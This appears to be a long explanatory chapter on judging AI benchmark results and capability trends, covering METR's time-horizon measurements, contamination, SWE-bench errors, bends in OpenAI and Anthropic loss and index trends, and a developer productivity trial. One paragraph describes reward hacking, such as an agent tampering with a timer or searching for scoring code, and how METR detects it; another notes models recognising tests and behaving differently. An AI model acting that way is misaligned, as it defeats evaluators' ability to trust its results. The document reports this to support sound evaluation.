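Contamination, the presence of test problems or answers in the training data, lets a model reproduce a memorised solution instead of working it out. A model that can solve 70% of a benchmark without memorisation, and has memorised the answers to a tenth of the problems, will score about 73%.

Evaluators can look for contamination by comparing a model's performance on public and private problems. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes such a check on the current suite, where 34 of the 228 tasks are public. Removing the public tasks changed most models' 50% horizons by 5 to 10%, but reduced Claude Opus 4.6's by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

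METR suspects that the difference reflects real strength on a few tasks, although it looks like contamination. Almost all of it came from RE-Bench, a set of five long, public machine-learning tasks. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one that Opus 4.5 had never completed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Anthropic's statement is not independent evidence, and simple checks can miss memorisation. But Opus 4.6 also does very well on other tasks that involve optimising a program, which memorising RE-Bench would not explain. There are so few long tasks that real strength on a handful of them can shift the horizon by hours.

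Developers can also raise a score without leaked answers, by training on similar problems. In December 2025, the forum post *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that only 14 tasks in METR's first suite took people between one and four hours. The best models' horizons were in that range for much of 2025, so one or two more successes could noticeably lengthen a horizon. The topics were public, mostly hacking contests and machine learning. The post did not accuse anyone of gaming the test, since developers have other reasons to train on such work. Models trained this way do get better at that work, but their horizons may then overstate their progress on other tasks.

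Gaps in the same small group of tasks can also lower an estimate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours but none of the six lasting two to four, most of which were hacking contests. Its estimated horizon was therefore 59 minutes.

Reward hacking means passing the check without doing the task. An agent told to speed up a program might tamper with the timer. Signs of reward hacking include impossibly good results and transcripts in which the agent searches for the scoring code. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for such runs, then several people review the runs and correct the scores. Counting a hacked run as a failure can make the score too low, because the model might have been able to do the task without cheating. It is better to close the loophole and rerun the task.

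Recent models are also getting better at recognising what kind of test they are taking, according to METR's *Notes*, and may behave differently as a result.

### Errors in both directions on SWE-bench Verified

A solution to a SWE-bench Verified problem counts as correct if it passes a set of automated tests. In February 2026, OpenAI concluded that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises their scores, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, which lowers them.

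These errors do not simply cancel out. Suppose a test requires a function name that the problem never mentions. A model that finds its own solution will fail, while one that remembers the original programmer's solution will pass. If a tenth of the tests were like this, an uncontaminated model could hardly score above 90%. A rise from 90% to 95% would then suggest memorisation rather than better programming.

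The best score fell short of the 88% forecast for the end of 2025, but the faults make this weak evidence that programming ability grew more slowly than the forecasters expected. Faulty tests may have lowered the score and contamination may have raised it, and it is unclear which effect was larger without a corrected score.

New test problems avoid contamination, at least for a while, but scores on them can't be compared directly with the scores in the old trend. To link the two, evaluators need to run some of the same models on both the old and new problems.

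### When the task suite changes

In January 2026, METR updated Time Horizon 1 to Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks and removed others, for a total of 228, and the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. These changes made the estimates for the best models more precise. The upper end of Opus 4.5's 95% interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest.

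The new suite also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, because it lowered the measured horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones. Between the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and GPT-5, the horizon doubled every 5.2 months on the old suite and every 3.6 months on the new one.

Costa used seven models with results on both suites to estimate the change of scale. One doubling on the old suite corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39. Dividing 165 days by 1.2 gives about 137 days, so the change of scale can explain most of the faster trend. But the estimate is rough. Costa calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a 10% change in scale would require about 31 models.

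METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days with the new suite. This is less reassuring than it seems because METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on that suite, so both versions of the long-run trend start from the same old estimates.

### How the analysis changes the result

The same tasks and runs can give different horizons depending on the calculation. Until March 3, 2026, METR's program for fitting success curves used too much regularization, a penalty that made the curves flatter. Correcting this reduced Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from about 14.5 hours to about 12.

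A small change in slope matters because most results for a strong model come from tasks much shorter than its horizon. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks. The fitted curve falls to 50% at 6.7 hours with a slope β of 0.8, and at 8.8 hours with a slope of 0.7. For a weak model, whose horizon is shorter than most tasks, a flatter curve shortens the horizon instead. The mistake therefore also made progress look slightly too fast.

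Better performance on short tasks can reduce a model's 50% horizon. When METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks, so the few that do occur make the fitted curve flatter, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Broken short tasks could therefore lengthen a strong model's 50% horizon.

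METR tried many other reasonable changes. The table shows their effects on Opus 4.6, starting from the corrected estimate of 12 hours.

| Change to the analysis | Resulting 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Cap all task lengths at eight hours | about 10 to 11 hours |
| Use the same slope for every model | just over 8 hours |
| Correct for noise in task lengths | 7.6 hours |
| Leave out public tasks | 7.2 hours |
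| Leave out public tasks and correct for noise | 5.3 hours |

Nearly all of METR's alternatives shortened the 50% horizon. METR says such choices generally leave the result inside the 95% interval, which runs from 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, but the result in the last row is right at the lower end. METR computes the interval by randomly resampling task families, tasks and attempts and refitting the curve each time. The interval therefore reflects chance in the selection of tasks, which METR considers the largest source of uncertainty, but not errors in the human times or the shape of the curve.

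Of the alternative curves, the one with a common slope for all models has the best support. METR left out one family of tasks at a time and tested how well each curve predicted the missing results, and the common slope did best. Nguyen and Fithian found that a common slope beat METR's usual method on 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy. An outsider could therefore reasonably prefer the common-slope estimate of Opus 4.6's horizon, about eight hours, to the published 12 hours.

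The human times are the hardest part to correct. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the tasks lack valid measured times. By METR's calculations, 80% of single human attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates are within a factor of four. The longest recorded lengths are probably overestimates, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if someone worked slowly or an expert guessed too high. This tends to inflate the horizons of the best models.

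Other errors in the human times may have the opposite effect. METR averages the times of successful human attempts only, and ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts lengthened the horizons by 28 to 47%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people. If METR did, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and the true horizon would be growing faster than in METR's trend.

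### Running out of range

METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours with its Time Horizon 1.1 suite are unreliable. To find where a model's success rate falls to 50%, evaluators need plenty of tasks on both sides of that point, and the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, which is less than one doubling above 16. The total of 228 tasks overstates how much useful data there is. According to *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, Opus 4.6 succeeded 98% of the time on the 82 tasks shorter than four minutes and 94% of the time on tasks of 16 minutes to 1.1 hours. Those results hardly help to distinguish a horizon of 10 hours from one of 40.

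The post asked why METR did not just pay for more long tasks. METR researchers replied that money was only part of the problem. Collecting human times for the existing suite had already taken several researcher-years, and the set was still incomplete. Work that takes a person more than 16 hours is also rarely self-contained, so an isolated test of that length is less like real work. METR and Epoch AI had built MirrorCode, a set of large tasks that require a model to recreate existing software, but it was less representative than the existing suite, and models seemed to have partly saturated it before it was finished. Even tests without long tasks are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* says many academics were shocked in 2024 that GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, cost about $100,000 to make.

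METR's second suite, TH2, followed in November 2026. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review, reports that TH2 adds tasks estimated to take people far longer, as well as tasks that are more open-ended. In one task that requires judgement, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers considered useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did.

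TH2 therefore extends the range and covers abilities that the earlier suite largely missed, but its results are harder to check. Most of its human times are estimates. Unlike a program, which a computer can test, an evaluation needs an expert to judge whether it is useful, and experts may disagree. If every model fails, the test can't show which one is better. Ho and colleagues describe the same problem for benchmarks on which models score 0%.

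Kinniment and colleagues state in the title of their November update that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. There were signs of this in June, when METR could not set an upper bound on the abilities of Claude Mythos 5 and wrote that it would need more hard tasks that were ready to use. Tasks that computers can score were running out, but Mythos 5 still had weaknesses on tasks that they can't score. On a separate, open-ended research task, for example, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information.

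METR researchers are also exploring cheaper methods, such as training AI systems to judge how difficult a task is, or using records of ordinary work. Many of these would not give results in human hours, so METR may be able to tell whether AI is greatly speeding up research but not whether the time horizon has passed 200 hours.

### Whether the scale has meaningful units

An accurate score can still mislead people about the speed of progress. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* argued that intellectual ability has no natural units, unlike running speed, where "twice as fast" has a definite meaning. Opus 4.5 scored about 75% on METR's first suite and GPT-5 about 70%, but Opus 4.5's time horizon was roughly twice as long. The same progress would look modest on a chart of scores but large on a chart of horizons. Treating hours as a literal scale of ability leads to strange conclusions,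 such as that the step from Opus 4.5 at 5.3 hours to Opus 4.6 at 12 hours was larger than all earlier progress in AI combined.

The Epoch Capabilities Index has a similar weakness, since the distances between its values depend on the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI assumes. Costa shows how much such a choice can matter with six models scored on both MMLU and MMLU-Pro, a harder test derived from it. Differences between models were about 1.3 times as large on MMLU-Pro as on MMLU when measured in percentage points, twice as large when measured in logarithms of the scores, and almost the same when measured in logarithms of the odds. The models keep the same order on all three scales, but the apparent size of an improvement depends on which scale is used.

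The best reply is that human time anchors METR's scale to something outside AI, which Nguyen and Fithian consider the scale's key idea. A doubled horizon means specifically that a model can do tasks in the suite that take people twice as long. A METR researcher also showed that the exponential trend does not depend on the logistic curve. The trend remained with a different curve, because task lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and raw scores have risen steadily. But human time is an imperfect anchor, since difficulty hardly changes between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30.

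Epoch AI claims that progress sped up in 2024, and three of its four measures show this change, so it is less likely to be an artefact of one scale. However, the three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, so they could share a distortion, for example if test designers began to favour problems that reasoning models are good at.

The criticism applies strongly to statements that AI has become twice as capable in general, and it weakens claims about acceleration. It applies much less to a forecast that a model will solve half of a specified set of 40-hour tasks by a certain date, because researchers can check that forecast without a unit of general ability.

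### How much independent evidence there is

Costa also audited the public evidence behind AI forecasts up to August 12, 2026. Of the 62 systems audited, only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon, so a forecast of time horizons from compute would rest on those seven. The gaps are also systematic. The audit found no compute estimates for 19 of the 27 closed models, including every closed model from 2026, and no METR horizons for any of the 35 models with downloadable weights.

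The audit's second finding is more serious for forecasts based on dates. Of 71 quantitative results, 52 came from METR's Time Horizon 1.1. If its tasks or human times contain a systematic error, all 52 results share it. By a standard measure of concentration, the whole record is equivalent to fewer than two independent sources of equal size.

The audit has limits, most of which Costa acknowledges. Costa selected the systems partly for an analysis of compute and capability, so the percentages do not describe AI research as a whole. The audit also counted only horizons from the newer suite, although METR had measured several models with downloadable weights on the old one in 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking. Forecasters who extrapolate over time don't need compute estimates, and Costa agrees that such forecasts can be useful. Developers also have much fuller private records.

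The measurement still depends on METR. The reanalyses by Nguyen and Fithian and by ErnestScribbler can reveal mistakes in METR's calculations, but they use METR's runs and human times, so they cannot show what results a different set of tasks would have given. Finding that out would take a second organisation with its own long tasks and human timings.

### A checklist for published scores

- Find the version of the test, the scaffold and the token budget. If they differ from those behind the trend, look for models that evaluators have run under both conditions.
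- See whether a larger budget or better tools would have raised the score. If nobody tried, treat it as a lower bound on ability.
- Compare results on public and private problems, or on old and new ones. A large gap calls for an explanation, though contamination is not the only possible one.
- Check whether people read the transcripts, looking for reward hacking in the successes and broken tasks in the failures.
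- Count the tasks near the model's limit, not the total. For a time horizon, also count how many of those have measured human times.
- If the score is close to 0% or to the highest achievable score, don't use it to estimate the size of an improvement.
- Recalculate the result with other reasonable methods, or find someone who has. If the forecast passes with some and fails with others, the measurement has not settled the matter.
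- Look for a similar result from another organisation using different tasks.

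## Deciding whether a new result breaks the trend

A trustworthy score can still be far from the forecast. It may be an oddity that the next model won't repeat, a single jump after which progress continues at its old pace, or the start of a new pace. These possibilities call for very different plans. If an index has been rising 14 points a year and jumps five points above its trend, every later forecast goes up by five points. If its slope doubles instead, the forecast for one year ahead goes up by 14 points and the forecast for two years ahead by 28.

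### Testing for a bend

A forecaster can start by checking whether the result lies inside the prediction interval. A 90% interval misses one result in ten even when the trend holds, so ten independent results have a 65% chance of including at least one miss. Two misses in a row on the same side would happen by chance about once in 200 times if the misses were independent, but they happen somewhat more often in practice because both forecasts share any error in the fitted line.

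The next step is to fit the data with and without a bend. A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one because it has more parameters to adjust, so the comparison needs a penalty. When Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up in 2024, one of its curves was a line that gained a bend only if this lowered the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = n · ln(RSS/n) + k · ln n

Here n is the number of scores, RSS is the sum of the squared misses, and k is the number of fitted parameters. Lower values are better, so an extra parameter has to shrink the first term by more than ln n to be worth adding. The table gives the values for the eight half-yearly scores from the backtest example (100, 103, 107, 109, 113, 116, 123 and 130).

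| Curve | Parameters | Sum of squared misses | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 25.7 | 13.5 |
| Line with a jump after the sixth score | 4 | 7.8 | 8.1 |
| Line with a bend at the sixth score | 4 | 0.8 | −10.1 |

The jump and the bend each add two parameters, a size and a date, which raises the BIC penalty by 4.2 points in each case. The bent line's closer fit easily offsets that penalty. The line rises 3.2 points every half year up to the sixth score and 7 points every half year after it.

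The seventh score alone could not show whether the trend had jumped or bent. It was 123, 3.8 points above the old line, and either curve could pass exactly through that one late point. After a jump, the eighth score should be about 126, and after a bend it should be 130, which is the eighth score in the example. If each score carried an error of three or four points, the forecaster would need several more scores to tell the two apart. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR's first sign of faster growth in time horizons in 2024 rested on only six models and was speculative until later models confirmed it.

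BIC works best with plenty of data and independent errors, which AI trends lack. With a dozen models, the forecaster should also repeat the analysis with each model removed in turn and with different rules for which models to include. Epoch AI prepared its data in four ways and found an acceleration in all of them. One way filled in a value for every day between record-setting models, because a developer that releases models more often can otherwise appear to be improving faster.

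A real change in ability should also appear on other measures, unless there is a reason it would not. Errors that shift every model's result by a similar factor, like many of those ErnestScribbler examined, leave the trend's slope almost unchanged. A false bend requires either an error that changes over time, such as one introduced by a new version of the test, or an uneven scale, like the one Nguyen and Fithian found for time horizons.

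A good fit still doesn't identify the cause of a bend in the trend. To find the cause, the forecaster has to list the possible explanations and work out what each implies for measurements nobody has made yet. Two cases from November 2026 show how hard this can be.

### The bend in OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 base models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on a fixed set of its own code kept out of training. Cotra and Denain fitted a line with one bend to these results. On this fit, log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The fit leaves out an unreleased model on OpenAI's chart. The ratio ranges from about four to ten depending on how METR fits the trend, according to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

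Loss fell by less than 0.09 between 2022 and February 2026 at the earlier pace, but at the later pace it falls by about 0.12 in nine months. A drop of 0.12 means that the probability a model gives to the correct next token rises by about 12% on average.

Scaling laws suggest that if a developer multiplies its compute by the same factor every year, its loss should fall by less each year. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) explains that loss follows a power law in model size, data and compute. With the constants fitted to Hoffmann's data, ten times the compute removes about a third of the reducible loss, which is the loss above the irreducible part. If the reducible loss is 0.30, the first tenfold increase removes 0.10, the next 0.07 and the one after that 0.04. OpenAI's loss instead fell faster over time, so either its compute or its methods changed abruptly, or the chart is misleading.

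The period before the bend was also unusual. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then began to improve again with GPT-5.3. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, whose loss was similar to that of GPT-5.5. OpenAI could therefore reach a lower loss in early 2025 with a bigger model, but its main models did not match it for another year.

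### An artefact, a larger run, or better research

The bend could come partly from how OpenAI measured loss. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart does not correct for this. Suppose a model's negative log probabilities for a text add up to 1,000. If the old tokenizer splits the text into 1,000 tokens, the loss per token is 1.00. If the new one splits it into 950 longer tokens, the loss is 1.05, although the model predicts the text equally well. The change could have hidden progress in 2024 and made the early part of the trend too flat. It cannot explain a bend in February 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove the problem.

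OpenAI admits that its test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts that it is. All 13 models predict the same text, so an unlucky choice of text should affect them similarly, which makes the differences between models more reliable than the individual values.

A more serious limitation is that the text is all code. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, expects some future gains to come from working out how much code to include in the training data. A model trained on more code should predict code better even if it gets no better at anything else, and on OpenAI's chart that would look the same as general progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public training recipes and datasets from each year from 2019 to 2025. Because the training data varied,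 they compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of by their loss on a fixed text. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. They trained each model with at most 10^19 operations, and they warn that data quality may matter less for large models. Still, a change in training data could plausibly produce both real and apparent progress.

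A larger training run would lower the loss without any new ideas. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart with training compute on the horizontal axis instead of dates. If the 2026 models lie on the same curve as the older ones, OpenAI only used more compute. If they lie below it, its methods or data improved.

The forum commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives an explanation that combines extra compute with a backlog of ordinary research. By this account, OpenAI struggled for about two years to scale up pretraining while its researchers kept finding improvements. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once it had solved its pretraining problems, OpenAI could apply those improvements together and use computing capacity that had been waiting for them. gw puts the next big step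 five to six months after Spud. Outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, so there was time for another one.

gw does not claim to know that this is true, but calls it the null hypothesis that other explanations have to beat, and criticises METR for leaving it out. It makes a prediction that the bend alone does not. A backlog is finite, so the fast decline should end once OpenAI has used it up. Spreading the whole fall in loss since 2022 evenly over the period gives between 0.04 and 0.05 a year. If nothing but the timing was unusual, loss should return to roughly that pace, less than a third of the current one.

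AI-assisted research would instead keep loss falling quickly, or make it fall faster, because each new model would help build the next. It probably contributed little to the start of the bend, because much of the research behind a model finished around March 2026 must date from 2025 or earlier, when AI agents were far weaker. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, also expects the main effect later. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that he sees a burst of advances in training algorithms, with AI contributing to them, as possible from 2027. AI could have contributed more to the models that followed in the summer and autumn. AI agents are well suited to some of that work, such as training small models on different datasets and comparing the results. For the bend as a whole, though, gw's explanation requires the fewest assumptions, because it accounts for both the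 flat years and the timing.

### Why the ability indices did not bend

Test scores did not show the speedup one might expect if base models suddenly began improving seven times as fast. Techkoll reports that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) nor the METR Capability Index (MCI), a similar measure that Kinniment and colleagues used in their November update, has a matching break.

The ECI could have revealed a large speed-up. The leading score has been rising 14 points a year, so if that pace had doubled in February, it would have added about eight points by September. That would have put the best model near 174, above the upper end of Epoch AI's prediction interval. GPT-6 Astra scored 166, almost exactly on the trend line. But a 25% speed-up would have added only two points, which nobody could have distinguished from noise.

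Ability can change without a change in loss because loss measures only the base model. Lorica gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with roughly the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o scores 127 on the ability scale and o3 scores 149, a difference of more than a year and a half of progress at the current pace. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which taught o3 to reason at length before answering. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on this second stage of training. Large-scale reinforcement learning raised ECI scores greatly while hardly changing loss, so someone who tracked only loss would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in 2024 and 2025.

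On December 5, Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich of METR suggested that this difference could explain why the indices stayed straight. According to Techkoll, they think models also differ in how well they turn additional output tokens into better results. How much OpenAI's models owe to this skill, and how much to a better base model, has changed over time, and both indices let models use output tokens freely. Suppose the index rises 14 points a year, 12 from better use of tokens and 2 from better base models. If better use of tokens later contributes 4 points and better base models contribute 10, loss bends sharply while the index continues in a straight line.

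METR published the idea as a research note, which gets less review than its reports. The idea holds only if gains from output tokens slowed at about the time base models started to improve faster. That timing could be a coincidence, or OpenAI could have moved people and computing power from work on output tokens to work on base models. Researchers can test the idea by giving OpenAI's models the same benchmarks with a small, fixed allowance of output tokens, or with no reasoning at all. If METR is right, scores under those conditions should start to rise faster with the models of early 2026. If the scores stay on a straight line, the fall in loss may reflect an improvement in predicting OpenAI's code that does not carry over to other tasks.

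The indices may also be slow to show a change in trend. The forum commenter dprkay (2026) suggests in *dprkay's Shortform* that they may tend to produce straight lines because people design new benchmarks in response to what models can do, and developers train models in response to benchmarks.

### A second company's loss

Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on December 4. In an update to its November analysis, METR concluded that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's. Techkoll reports METR's view that part of this difference may come from the years before 2026, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat and Anthropic's kept falling. The two companies measured loss on different texts, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared, not the values.

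Anthropic had not stalled, so it had less of a backlog to apply at once, and its trend bent less. This supports gw's explanation for much of OpenAI's bend. But if Anthropic's loss did start falling faster, a backlog peculiar to OpenAI can't be the full explanation. Larger training runs and help from AI could be causes at both companies. Anthropic's curve also makes an error in OpenAI's test set a less likely explanation, because Anthropic used its own data.

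### Whether Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast

The dispute over Anthropic concerns test scores instead of loss. After eleven weeks of work with access to the company's internal data, METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. AP (2026) summarised this more broadly, as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR is uncertain how far the result carries over to abilities in real work.

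The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It includes Anthropic's internal benchmarks, so its values do not match the public index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's results:

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025 compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main fit to Anthropic's models | 1.9 times |
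| 95% interval for that fit | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

In the main fit, the rate rises from about 15 points a year to about 29. The lower end of the third row shows that the acceleration almost disappears under at least one set of choices. METR suggests two possible reasons why the figure for all developers is lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look too fast, or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than other companies do. Many of the benchmarks are also close to saturation.

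When few models come after a bend in the trend, the estimated change in slope depends heavily on where the bend is placed. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, it calculated that its index was rising 1.86 times as fast as before if the bend came at Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.28 times as fast if it came at the next model, Opus 4.6. The higher figure relied almost entirely on Mythos Preview, which belongs to a larger class of models than Opus. Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, fell on the old trend line. This pattern could reflect either a single jump from a larger model or a new slope.

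### What the internal models add

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, acknowledges that in November, one could still argue from the public models alone that there was a single jump at Mythos and the pace was otherwise unchanged. METR also had scores for several unreleased models, and Mowshowitz thinks these rule out that explanation. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 times, in an earlier Anthropic document, to about 1.9.

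dprkay redrew METR's chart in several ways to test this. A jump at Mythos on its own does not fit, but a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fits quite well. If the faster slope starts ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to allow time for its effect on research to appear, the ratio is 1.69. Allowing for a jump therefore removes about a quarter to a third of the extra pace in METR's estimate and leaves the rest.

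With a separate line for each class of models, the Opus models rise by 34.8 points a year and the Mythos models by 27 to 29, so the lines would soon cross if both continued. dprkay suspects that Opus models are catching up because Anthropic can now train them on outputs from Mythos. If so, part of the Opus models' fast progress will end when they have caught up.

The internal models also provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated models would. Two of them have the same dates as public models and differ from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress, so dprkay thinks they are other versions of the same models. On a line rising 15 points a year, a model tested two months before release will also appear 2.5 points too high if it is plotted by test date and the older models by release date. dprkay adds that the error bars are very large and that the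 whole bend could be noise that happens to match what people expected.

### What outsiders cannot check

Anyone can refit the published AECI scores, but judging what caused the acceleration depends on evidence that Anthropic redacted. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls that judgement substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, according to Bot Mutiny.

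Publishing the redacted evidence might not settle the question. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it. But other analysts could then debate the same evidence instead of having to trust METR's judgement. METR took no payment from Anthropic, although it notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

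An earlier disagreement shows how much a public summary can leave out. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private numbers that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with that, but a reader could equally have taken it to mean 1.3. The difference mattered because METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

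### Reasoning training that arrived late

A rival explanation for the acceleration does not involve help from AI. After METR's report came out, nostalgebraist split the public ECI by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a forum thread that the writer has kept adding to. The 2024 acceleration came mainly from OpenAI, whose pace roughly doubled when it introduced reasoning models and whose models were the frontier for a while. Anthropic's pace did not change in 2024 but roughly doubled in late 2025. Because its pace had been slightly higher to begin with, Anthropic caught up and took the lead.

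Each company has therefore sped up once, by about the same factor. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up to coding agents, because agents were too weak in 2024. nostalgebraist questions attributing Anthropic's to them, since Anthropic could have begun large-scale reasoning training a year after OpenAI.

Several facts fit this reading. If two separate accelerations had affected everyone, the frontier would be moving at four times its original pace, and it isn't. METR's lower estimate for all developers, 1.4, also points to something particular to Anthropic. Researchers at OpenAI use AI heavily too. dprkay reads an OpenAI chart as showing that token spending by a researcher at the 90th percentile doubled in five weeks of the summer, to $7,500 a day. If such use doubles the pace of progress, the trend in OpenAI's scores should have steepened a second time, and so far it hasn't. The effect might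 take longer to appear, since training a model takes months and researchers need time to learn how to use better tools. In April, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research done without significant help from AI.

METR's finding about training compute is weaker evidence against the late-arrival reading than it looks, because a company can move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning while its total grows no faster than before. The release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, eight months before the bend, is also weaker evidence than it looks. The model could already reason at length before answering, but the argument is about how much reinforcement learning Anthropic did, not when it started.

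The loss curve is a better test. Kaplan points out that reinforcement learning hardly changes pretraining loss, so a late expansion of reinforcement learning can't explain why Anthropic's loss seems to have fallen faster in 2026. Something else must have improved pretraining, possibly AI-assisted research. This evidence is limited because the change in loss is unclear and came after the bend in Anthropic's test scores. Hiring could also have contributed. According to dprkay, two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned it, and one called it the biggest factor.

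Late reasoning training may therefore explain much of the original bend, while help from AI may have become more important during 2026. METR thinks that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration of late 2025, and its 80% estimate is for the current acceleration. dprkay guesses that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and has only recently reached twice the old one. There is fairly strong public evidence that Anthropic's scores are rising faster, but much weaker evidence that AI is responsible for most of the speedup.

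### Measurements that would separate the explanations

The competing explanations make different predictions for 2027, and forecasters can write them down now.

| Measurement | If AI-assisted research is the main cause | If another cause is |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | Keeps falling by 0.156 a year or more | Slows towards 0.04 to 0.05 a year once the backlog of research and spare compute runs out |
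| Anthropic's AECI | Rises by more than 29 points a year as better models speed up research further | Stays near 29 points a year, as OpenAI's pace stayed steady after 2024 |
| OpenAI's scores on the ECI | Bend upwards a second time | Continue at their present slope |
| Loss plotted against training compute | Each new model needs much less compute than the last for the same loss | New models lie on the old curve, if larger runs are the cause |

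A break in the trend could show up in the AECI fairly soon. If Anthropic's pace rose by another 50%, to about 43 points a year, its best model would be seven points above the present trend after six months, more than the 4.5-point margin Epoch AI allows for a new leading model on its own index. A smaller or more gradual change would take a year or more to detect.

None of these measurements is decisive alone. OpenAI's loss could keep falling quickly because the company keeps building much larger models, and progress could slow despite growing help from AI if computing power ran short. Developers could rule out many such explanations by publishing the training compute next to each loss value. They could also measure their old base models' loss per character on a larger and more varied set of new texts, which would show whether the bends of 2026 still appear on a different test.

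## Checking whether a benchmark trend holds for real work

A benchmark trend can continue as forecast and still be a poor guide to real work. Forecasters use these trends to predict how much faster programmers will work, how much usable software they will produce, or how often researchers will make discoveries. Since 2025, several teams have measured these things directly, mostly in software.

### A trial with experienced programmers

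Becker, Rush and colleagues ran a randomised trial for METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, in open-source projects that typically had over a million lines of code. The developers had worked on these projects for five years on average.

Each developer first listed real tasks and estimated how long they would take with and without AI. For each task, a simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Because the developers had defined the tasks before the coin toss, they could not appear more productive just by writing longer code or splitting a job into several small ones.

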